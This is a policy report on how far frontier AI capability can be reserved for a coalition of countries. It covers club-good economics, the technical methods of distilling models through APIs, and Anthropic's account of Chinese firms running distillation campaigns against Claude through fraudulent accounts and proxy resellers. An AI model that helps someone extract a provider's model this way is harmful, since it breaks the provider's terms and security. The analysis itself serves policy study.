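# Distillation, theft and imitation: how far frontier AI capability can be kept from outsiders

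## Excluding outsiders and the small-coalition problem

A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time. Other countries use these models on terms that those companies and their governments set. Some researchers and officials want these other countries to pool money, computing power and scientists to build frontier models together. An obvious way to attract members is to reserve the results for them, but AI capability is hard to keep from outsiders. They may train their own models on the text that a frontier model produces, steal the file that holds the model, hire the people who built it, or rediscover the methods. The more easily they can do so, the less a country gains by joining.

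Sweden faces this choice now. It cannot build frontier models alone because the chips, talent and data are mostly in the United States and China, as Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) point out in *Access is Not Safety*. It cannot count on buying access either. On 2 June 2026 the American company Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to Europe, letting organisations such as NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency use Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national. It lifted the order on 1 July. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want Sweden to help found a partnership of mid-sized economies. Sweden would contribute low-carbon electricity, researchers and a strong technology and financing sector, and would get guaranteed access to the partnership's models and a say in their training.

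Sweden could also stay out and wait. If a model about as good as the partnership's became available a few months later, free to download or cheap to imitate, Sweden would have lost a few months and saved a great deal of money. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading cluster of chips from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that a full programme would cost very roughly $500 billion over four years.

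Both works argue against waiting. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that freely published models trail the best closed ones by more than six months, though they also cite a lag of only three months in certain capabilities. They expect the gap to grow once security agencies in the leading states start to block publication. Leicht considers the "fast-follower", a developer that aims to stay a steady few months behind the leaders. If the United States restricts access to its best models, the follower cannot see what to copy. If it does not, importing the models is cheaper than following them. This argument leaves out the possibility that governments restrict the best models but the capability spreads anyway through staff, theft or independent work, in which case waiting may well be worthwhile.

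### Public, private and club goods

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its provider can deny it to people who do not pay or join. A sandwich is both, which makes it a private good. National defence is neither, or nearly so, which makes it a public good. An army that protects one household also protects the neighbours, whether or not they pay taxes. A fenced swimming pool is a club good because its owners can keep strangers out, but one more swimmer takes nothing from the others until the pool gets crowded.

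Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, observed that economists had modelled only the two extremes. The best number of people to share a purely private good is one person or one family, and for a purely public good there is no upper limit. Most things that people share lie between the two, so Buchanan treated the number of members as something to solve for. Each new member of a swimming club lowers everyone else's dues but adds to the crowding, and the club is at its best size when the saving from one more member equals the nuisance of the extra crowding. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) describes the same property in roads, where an extra driver slows the others only when the road is busy.

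An AI model fits this scheme fairly well. Its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are a file, so Norway can have a copy without leaving less for Sweden. But running the model takes chips, and a chip that is busy with a Norwegian request cannot serve a Swedish one at the same time. Abecassis and colleagues note that the cost of running a model likewise grows with the number of users, while the cost of training it does not. A club that trains models therefore has good reason to want many members, who can split the huge fixed cost and buy more chips to relieve the crowding. This reasoning assumes that the club can keep non-members from using its models.

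A joint project could not keep all of its benefits from outsiders. If its members test their models more carefully, and so make a cross-border accident less likely, outsiders become safer too without contributing. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey give safety as one of their two reasons for a partnership, but this kind of safety is a public good, and countries have a poor record of paying for public goods voluntarily.

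### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Suppose there are twenty identical countries. Twenty is a plausible number, since in 2026 twenty countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, jointly called for measures to control frontier AI models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Signing a statement is easy, but a real contribution could mean paying for careful testing and accepting slower development. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that each such contribution costs the country making it 3.5 and gives each of the twenty, including the contributor, a benefit of 1.

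A country acting alone would give up 3.5 to gain 1, so it does nothing. If all twenty contribute, each gains 20, gives up 3.5 and ends up 16.5 better off. Some of them could form a coalition that does whatever is best for its members as a group. Each contribution is worth 1 to every member, so a coalition of three would gain a total of 3 from each contribution, less than the 3.5 given up, and it does nothing. In a coalition of four, every member contributes, and each gains 4, gives up 3.5 and ends up 0.5 better off.

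This coalition of four is stable. If a member left, the other three would stop contributing and the leaver would lose its 0.5. An outsider has no reason to join, because it already gets 4 without contributing, and as a fifth member it would get 5, contribute 3.5 and keep 1.5. A coalition of ten is unstable because each member keeps 6.5 by staying but would get 9 by leaving, since the other nine would still find it worthwhile to contribute. The gain from leaving is 2.5 at every size above four, since a leaver saves the 3.5 and loses only the 1 that its own contribution gave it.

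| Members | Each member keeps | A member that leaves gets | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 16.5 | 19 | 2.5 |

Full cooperation would be worth 330 to the twenty countries together, but the stable coalition of four produces only 66. The gap widens when the stakes are higher. If each contribution gives every country 2 instead of 1, with the cost still at 3.5, full cooperation is worth 730. But two countries are now enough to make contributing worthwhile, so a third does better by leaving, and the stable coalition shrinks to two and produces 73. With a hundred countries and the original benefit and cost, the stable coalition still has four members.

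Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this the "small coalition paradox". Most of the formal work on the problem comes from climate policy, which is also his subject. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models of treaties that no third party can enforce, and in both the treaties did little when many countries shared the resource. Carraro and Siniscalco, in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, likewise found that only a few countries choose to cooperate. In Nordhaus's simple model, countries choose how deeply to cut their emissions, and stable coalitions have two or three members however many countries there are. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient one.

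Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts the pessimistic result with a rival thesis from cooperative game theory, on which all the countries can form a "grand stable coalition". The outcome depends largely on what the others do when one country leaves. In the example, they adjust and keep contributing. If the other nineteen stopped contributing at once, the leaver would drop from 16.5 to nothing, so no country would leave. But that threat is hard to believe, because each of the nineteen would lose 15.5 by carrying it out. Nordhaus raises the same objection to such threats in general, that they hurt the countries that carry them out.

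The four members could also use side payments to bring in a fifth country, because its contribution is worth 4 to them and costs it only 2.5 net. In the 1993 version of their paper, Carraro and Siniscalco conclude that payments financed by the coalition itself can enlarge it, in some schemes until it includes everyone. But this requires some form of commitment. In the example, once the fifth country has joined, each of the original four would do better to leave while the others continued. Leicht expects the same problem in an AI coalition, with the United States offering individual members data centres and exemptions from export controls if they defect. He proposes that members hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, in a form that a defector cannot take back.

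### Exclusive benefits and penalties

If members get a benefit worth E that outsiders do not, a member of the group of ten keeps 6.5 plus E. A country that leaves still gets 9, so it gains 2.5 minus E by leaving. Once E exceeds 2.5, no member wants to leave, every outsider wants to join, and the coalition can grow to all twenty. A penalty of the same size on outsiders has the same effect. If E is only 2, a member still gains 0.5 by leaving, and the coalition shrinks back to four. Real countries differ from one another, so in practice membership would fall off more gradually. In either case, only the part of E that outsiders cannot get another way matters.

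Members of Nordhaus's "climate club" agree on a minimum carbon price, say $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and penalize non-members with a uniform tariff of perhaps 2 per cent on everything they import from them. In his model of fifteen regions, the United States would lose $10 billion a year if it alone stayed out, and its extra emissions would do $16 billion of damage to everyone else, so the penalty is about the right size. He found no stable coalition that cut emissions by more than a minimal amount without penalties, but he found high participation with low tariffs for carbon prices up to $50 a ton.

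One of Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club is that members can exclude or penalise outsiders at relatively low cost to themselves. Tariffs meet this condition in his model because the countries that levy them gain from them. Withholding an AI model meets it less easily, because a company that sells access loses customers when its government cuts foreigners off, although this would matter less to a publicly funded project. Tariffs also have the advantage that outsiders cannot replicate access to the club's market, whereas they may be able to replicate its AI model. However, Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, agrees that a treaty has to enforce participation but warns that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy.

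### What a coalition would have to keep in

Understanding what benefit can leak requires a rough idea of how developers make a model. They begin with pretraining, in which a program has the model go through an enormous quantity of text, predicting each word from the words before it, and adjusts the weights after each guess to make the right word a little more likely. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. The developers then use the same procedure to train it on good responses to many kinds of request, written by people or other models, until it produces similar ones. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts (with automatic tests, if the task is to write code), and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

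The finished capability has five components, and each would have to be kept from outsiders in a different way. Outputs are the text, code and actions that the model produces for its users. To keep outputs from outsiders, a coalition would have to serve only its members and ensure that they did not pass the outputs on, since an outsider can train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation. Narrower restrictions are possible. Leicht reports, for example, that Anthropic sells its most advanced models but limits their use for developing rival frontier models.

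Anyone who holds a model's weights and has enough chips can run it without permission. Excluding outsiders therefore requires that no copy leaves the coalition's secure data centres and that nobody publishes the weights. This would be harder for a multinational project than it is for a single company. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey hope to train models across data centres in several countries, which would mean more sites to guard. A member that joined because it feared losing access will also want a copy of the weights on its own soil.

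Methods are the algorithms, data recipes and engineering know-how used to produce the weights. They are the least rival component, because a trick that cuts the cost of training works just as well for the tenth developer who learns it as for the first. Keeping them from outsiders requires secrecy, which means publishing no papers and telling employees only what their jobs require.

A rival that hires an engineer gains both her labour and the methods she knows, while her old employer keeps the methods but loses her labour. Companies can protect their methods by paying and treating staff well enough that they stay, or by holding them to contracts when they leave. Leicht's plan depends on American companies failing to do so. He wants the project to recruit around 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each and about 3,000 technical staff, largely from frontier companies, and he describes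 the hiring as a "somewhat legal" kind of industrial espionage. He adds that it may not work for much longer, because the companies increasingly wall their teams off from one another.

Compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, is rival, bulky and expensive, and it comes closest to an ordinary private good. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 proposal that includes a US-led allied project, relies on access to advanced chips as a key incentive for countries to take part. But a coalition of middle powers could itself be denied chips. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the US has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, against 15 for China and 5 for the EU. Leicht thinks his project would need some three million advanced chips. Washington could easily block their export, since the supply runs through a single American firm, Nvidia.

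An outsider with the weights and enough compute can run today's model, but it would need methods, staff and far more compute to build next year's. Stolen weights would lose value quickly for a thief without a research team.

### Rules and facts

A coalition can have a rule against sharing a capability and still fail to keep it from outsiders. Formal exclusion is a rule that denies outsiders the capability, such as an export order, a licence condition or a treaty clause. Effective exclusion means that outsiders actually lack it. Meta's licence for Llama, a family of models with published weights, prohibits most military uses, as Abecassis and colleagues note, but nothing in the files stops an army that has downloaded them from using them. A country can also lack the capability when no rule excludes it, for example when a developer publishes its weights without conditions but the country doesn't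 have the chips to run the model at scale.

The order of June 2026 was a plain case of formal exclusion. How much Europe lost depended on how much better Mythos was than the models Europeans could still use. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". When the premium is small, even a strict rule does outsiders little harm. The paper also describes a "Chokepoint World" in which the premium is large and progress is fast. This would require companies to find ways to block distillation and keep their algorithms and data secret, compute to keep driving large gains, and the United States to hold its lead in chips.

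Exclusion from a given model is also effective only until outsiders match it. An outsider eight months behind matches the members' January model in September. The rule has denied it eight months of use, and by September the members have a newer model.

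## How a model's outputs train an imitator

Distillation means adjusting the weights of one model, the student, to bring its outputs closer to those of another, the teacher. It does not require access to the teacher's weights. An outsider who distils a coalition's model ends up with a different file, often a much smaller one, that behaves like the original in some respects. How closely it does so depends on how much of the teacher's output the outsider can observe and how good the student was at the start.

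### Matching probabilities

Distillation began as a way for companies to shrink their own models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted the accuracy of a very large network, or of several networks whose predictions they averaged, without the computing power such systems need to serve many users. So they trained a small network to copy the larger system.

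A network that labels photographs gives every possible label a probability. For a picture of a BMW, a good network puts nearly all the probability on the right label, but it still gives "garbage truck" a much higher probability than "carrot". A student network trained on all these probabilities, instead of only the correct label, also learns which things resemble one another, which helps it label pictures outside its training set.

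The difficulty is that the interesting probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues enlarge them with a setting called the temperature. The network's last layer computes a raw score $z_i$ for each label $i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Suppose the scores are 10 for BMW, 5 for garbage truck and 1 for carrot. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 0.993, 0.007 and 0.0001. At $T=5$ they are 0.65, 0.24 and 0.11, so the order is the same but the two smaller probabilities are now large enough to affect the imitator's training.

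Training drives down a number called the loss. Write $p_i^{(T)}$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q_i^{(T)}$ for the student's, and $c$ for the correct label, if anyone knows it. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\,T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)} \;-\; \alpha \log q_c^{(1)}$$

The first term is smallest when the student's softened probabilities equal the teacher's. The second rewards the student for getting the right answer, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a fairly low weight $\alpha$ on it. The factor $T^2$ compensates for softening, which shrinks the first term's effect on the student's parameters by about the same factor.

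"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports an experiment on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller one made 146 when it trained on the correct labels alone, and 74 when it also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. When the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training images, it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set, after they corrected one number that made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the large network gave for other digits, such as a 2 that looks a little like a 3.

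### What an API makes possible

At each step, a language model solves a labelling problem. It gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and picks one. A developer with full access to the teacher can therefore apply the same loss at every step. But this requires all the teacher's probabilities and a vocabulary that both models share. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that the strongest available models usually meet neither requirement.

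An API customer usually gets only the text. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.04, and the customer sees "Canberra". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out what this does to the mathematics. The teacher's list of probabilities collapses to a 1 for the token that appeared and a 0 for every other, and the loss becomes

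$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log q(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer. This is the ordinary procedure for training a model on good answers, and it makes no difference to the program whether a person or another model wrote them. *SODA* (2026) describes it as the dominant way of distilling models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose APIs give access only to generated text.

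The teacher can also grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning, by scoring or ranking them. A score is text, so an API is enough for this too, but a score conveys much less than a full answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that reinforcement learning is good at strengthening what a model can already do and poor at introducing knowledge it lacks.

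On-policy distillation deals with a weakness of learning from the teacher's text. A student that trains only on good answers gets practice in continuing from good beginnings, but in use it has to continue from its own beginnings, mistakes included. In the on-policy version the student writes the answer, and the program compares the two models' probabilities at every token the student wrote:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid w_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid w_{<t})\big)$$

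Here $w_{<t}$ is the part of the student's answer before token $t$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. The student gets a correction at each token instead of one score at the end. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the student improved quickly on competition mathematics, then stalled and sometimes got worse again, especially when the teacher came from a different model family.

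This method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the teacher did not write, so it can't be used through a text-only API. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the general approach behind the substitutes, in which the developer collects several teacher answers to a prompt and uses them to build feedback on the student's own attempts. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and they reward the student for answers that the discriminator classifies as the teacher's. The discriminator has to keep training alongside the student. When they froze it, the student learned within about 300 steps to score well by writing extremely long answers.

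| Method | What it needs from the teacher | Possible when the API returns only text? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities for every possible next token, and a shared vocabulary | No |
| Training on text | Answers to many prompts | Yes |
| Teacher as grader | Scores or rankings of the student's answers | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities at each token the student writes | Only through substitutes built from the teacher's text |

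None of these methods recovers the teacher's weights or architecture. If a model only multiplied ten inputs by ten weights and added up the results, ten well-chosen queries would reveal every weight. A large language model has hundreds of billions of weights in many layers, and different settings of them can produce identical outputs. Renumbering the units in a layer, for example, changes the weight file but not the model's behaviour. Hinton and colleagues remark that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its particular weights, and they suggest thinking of it as a mapping from inputs to outputs. Distillation copies part of that mapping, while someone who steals the weights gets all of it, including abilities that no customer has thought to ask for.

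### From prompts to a trained student

Training an imitator starts with choosing prompts, because the imitator mostly learns what the prompts elicit from the original model. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, built one collection of training data for imitating ChatGPT in general. It contained about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on a public website, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on public message boards. They built another for a single task, answering short factual questions about the subjects of Wikipedia articles. They took ten sample questions with answers, showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for more like them until they had 6,000.

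Next, the developer collects the teacher's answers and filters them. Gudibande and colleagues removed duplicates and non-English conversations. For mathematics or code, the developer can also check answers automatically and discard the wrong ones, which leaves a dataset better than the teacher's average output. The developer then fine-tunes the student on what remains. Gudibande and colleagues made a single pass through the data and computed the loss only on ChatGPT's words, because the aim was to copy its answers, not the users' questions.

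After that, reinforcement learning can take over, with automatic tests or a teacher as the grader. By then the student sometimes produces decent answers, which the grader can reward. When Chi and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the discriminator could tell the two models apart too easily, and the student ended up worse. Wang and colleagues combine imitation with reinforcement learning, using the teacher's probabilities to decide which words in a successful answer deserve the most credit. On ten mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average score of a student with 4 billion weights from 46.3 to 59.0 per cent, against 56.0 with on-policy distillation alone. An API customer without the teacher's probabilities could not use this method.

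### Why worked solutions teach more than answers

Recent models write out their reasoning step by step, in a reasoning trace, before they answer. In one school problem, Jack drives 37,000 miles every four months, and the question is how far he drives in nine years. A student model trained on only the question and the answer, 999,000, has to learn to jump from one to the other. The trace supplies the steps in between. A year has three four-month periods, so Jack drives 111,000 miles a year and 999,000 miles in nine years. Each step is small enough for a weak model to learn, and the same steps turn up in thousands of other problems.

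Learning to write out the steps also changes what the student can do afterwards. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more steps gives it more computation for the problem. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, varied how many steps a small model learned to write out in arithmetic exercises. With enough steps, it matched and then outperformed a model that wrote fewer steps but had help from an external search program.

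In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) measured the difference by training Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter open-weight model from Meta, either on questions and final answers alone or on traces from one of three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

| What the 3B student trained on | GSM8K (% correct) | MATH (% correct) |
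|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |

On the school problems, the student scored about 50 points higher when trained on traces than when trained on answers. On the competition problems, the gap was between 1 and 5 points. Allouah and colleagues do not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that school problems need only arithmetic, which the student already knew and could use once it learned to set out its working. Its score of under 1 per cent before training suggests that it was hardly attempting the problems in a usable form. Competition problems need mathematics that a 3B model may not know.

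The student's limits seem to have mattered more than the teacher's strength. In the main experiment, the same student scored about 57 per cent on GSM8K and 15 per cent on MATH after learning from an open 7B model, much the same as with the commercial teachers. It learned less from summaries of the reasoning, which several companies show their customers, than from full traces, but still learned a good deal.

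### Style, skill and knowledge

Early imitation models looked better than they were. Gudibande and colleagues trained base models of 1.5B, 7B and 13B parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one. They rated about 70 per cent of the best imitator's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

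Training on the general conversations did not make the 13B model more accurate on factual tests, however. On Natural Questions, the benchmark of Wikipedia questions, it got 20 per cent right before any imitation and 15 per cent after training on those conversations. After training on the 6,000 questions made for this one task, it got 27 per cent, compared with ChatGPT's 31. The general data did not improve results on tests of coding or broad knowledge either. Adding more of it did not help, but moving to a larger base model did.

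The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did the same 13 per cent of the time before imitation training and 81 per cent after it. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83 per cent of the time. The imitator's answers sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT's but were more often wrong. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* identifies a related problem in training from text. Text mixes the teacher's decisions with its phrasing, so a small student has to devote effort to learning both.

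Gudibande and colleagues concluded that pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. This still looks broadly right, but their imitation data came from ordinary chat, and their base models were weak by later standards. Training on long reasoning traces later gave different results for problem-solving. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published R1, a model that writes such traces, along with six students. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek made each student by fine-tuning an open-weight model from the Qwen family (made by the Chinese company Alibaba) or the Llama family on 800,000 samples of R1's output, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

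| Model | AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | GPQA Diamond, science (%) | LiveCodeBench, code (%) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
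| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |
| Qwen 32B with reinforcement learning and no teacher | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 | not given |

The 32B student came within about ten points of its teacher on all three percentage scores, despite having a small fraction of its weights. It also did far better than the same base model trained for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher. On hard problems, worked solutions evidently taught a model of this size much more than trial and error did.

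The results for the 1.5B student are much more mixed. DeepSeek calls it remarkable that such a small model beat the best closed models, and it did score three times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. But it scored only half as high as GPT-4o on code. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, it scored 33.8 per cent, when guessing would give 25. A small model can store the habits of solving competition problems but much less chemistry and biology. Judging the leak from the mathematics scores alone would therefore greatly overestimate it.

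### How much depends on the student

How much an outsider gains from distillation depends heavily on the base model. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) compares several models before and after distillation. After learning from R1, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30.4 to 49.0 per cent on GPQA and from 10 to 50.4 on the AIME, a mathematics test. Qwen3-8B, a newer model of the same size that could already reason well, gained much less. After learning from an improved R1 that scored 81 on GPQA, it rose from 76 to 86 on the AIME but barely changed on GPQA, scoring about 61 compared with 62 before.

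Gai and colleagues studied whether a student can learn to do alone what a teacher does with outside help. They ran Qwen3-1.7B inside a harness, a program that calls a model many times and manages the results. The harness collected independent solutions to competition problems and had the model merge them into better ones. It used 85 calls in all and scored 43.6 per cent. A copy of the model, trained on complete records of these runs and answering in a single call, levelled off near 36 per cent. Letting the training change more of the copy's weights added only 2.2 points, but a 4-billion-parameter student closed the gap.

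They argue that the obstacle is fundamental for at least some tasks. Each call to a model may be a simple look-up, but a search that chains many look-ups together can require computation that a network of fixed depth cannot do in a single pass, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true. An outsider training on answers from a system that makes dozens of calls per question may therefore need a larger model than the one inside that system.

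A student can sometimes outperform its teacher, depending on what the teacher is. Gudibande and colleagues regard the teacher's ability as a rough upper bound, but *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes that students have sometimes done better than teachers of the same capacity. In a speech-recognition experiment, Hinton and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten networks and trained one network, the same size as each of the ten, on the result. This student classified 60.8 per cent of the audio frames correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for a single network trained in the ordinary way and 61.1 per cent for the ten-network average that taught it. In the toy puzzles of Gai and colleagues, students several times larger than the model inside the harness eventually outperformed their teacher.

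Chi and colleagues trained a 14B student on GPT-5-Chat's outputs. With GPT-4o as the judge, the student then scored 52.1 on a set of chat prompts, against 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat itself. But the student had scored 50.0 before distillation, and on another of the four test sets it was already ahead of GPT-5-Chat, by 50.0 to 49.9. Because the open 14B model scored about as well as GPT-5-Chat from the start, these tests cannot show whether distillation closed a gap in ability. The comparison between training methods is more useful. On the three test sets that differed from the training data, plain imitation of the text helped the student little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse, while the discriminator method improved its scores on all three.

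Imitation alone cannot teach a student to solve problems at which the teacher always fails. Reinforcement learning can, if something other than the teacher grades the student's answers, such as a test suite for a program, but the outsider is then doing its own research and paying for it.

### The compute bill

Wani and colleagues estimate that distillation produced an 8B model with about 2,000 times less compute than training one from scratch. For training from scratch, they count six operations per weight for each token of training text. Qwen3-8B trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.26 million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. For distilling the improved R1 into an 8B student, they count two operations per teacher weight for each token the teacher writes, and six per student weight for each token the student trains on. With 600 million tokens, the total is about 622 H100 hours,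 nearly all for running the teacher.

The number of tokens is a guess that assumes 750 per sample. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 used an average of 8,793 on a set of competition problems. But even ten times as many tokens would bring the total to only about 6,000 hours, half a per cent of the hours needed to train from scratch.

A more serious problem with comparing the two figures is that the distilled model required both. It began as Qwen3-8B, on which Alibaba had already spent the 1.26 million hours, so the total is 1.26 million hours plus 622. Distillation seemed to need almost no compute because Alibaba had already trained the base model and given it away.

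Distillation would still account for little of the compute needed to build a frontier-sized student, but the outsider would also need a base model of frontier size and quality, which it could download only if somebody had published one. Wani and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4o, a 2024 model, took about 28 million H100-hours. An outsider without a suitable base would need compute on that scale before it could start distilling.

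The teacher's text could not cheaply replace the pretraining data either. Suppose the student is as large as the teacher and trains only on text the teacher writes. By the formulas of Wani and colleagues, each token takes two operations per weight to write and six to learn from, while ordinary text takes only six. The computation rises by a third, unless the teacher's text is so much better that the student needs far less of it. The outsider would probably not run the teacher, but it would have to buy all those tokens from the company that does.

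A large student model also costs more to run than a small one. Distillation can save an outsider with a strong base model much of the work that follows pretraining, including collecting human-written answers and some of the reinforcement learning, in which a model finds good solutions by trial and error. How much this helps at the frontier is uncertain. DeepSeek found distillation economical and effective for small models, but wrote that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and reinforcement learning on a larger scale.

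## How much distillation has narrowed the gap

Chinese developers are the main test case for how much outsiders gain from distillation. Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to the country. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), two leading Chinese developers, combined. Yet the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American ones. US officials attribute this mainly to distillation. If they are right, a coalition that sold access to its models would give outsiders much of the capability its members had paid to develop. Several researchers who train models themselves think that distillation explains much less, and less each year.

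### The accusations

The accusations began with R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek published in January 2025. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI recalls in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, on the site Interconnects, that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of manipulating OpenAI's API to reveal reasoning traces hidden from customers. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. OpenAI made similar claims in a February 2026 letter to the House of Representatives' committee on China.

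Later that month Anthropic published a more detailed accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The exchange counts below are Anthropic's, and the token estimates use Lambert's range of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Company | Exchanges (more than) | Tokens, roughly | What the company was after, according to Anthropic |
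|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding by agents, tool use |

The companies bought access from proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces worked solutions that small models learn a lot from. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

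Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the three companies with "high confidence", based on internet addresses, shared payment methods and metadata that in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check the counts. It also has a stake, since the three companies compete with it and its post argues for chip export controls it already supported. But Lambert, who doubts that distillation matters as much as Anthropic suggests, uses the same figures without disputing them.

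In April 2026, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed it was close to the best American models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials alleged theft of intellectual property, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, was more careful. He called distillation legitimate when developers use it to make smaller and more efficient models, but objected to doing it covertly and on a large scale. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*.

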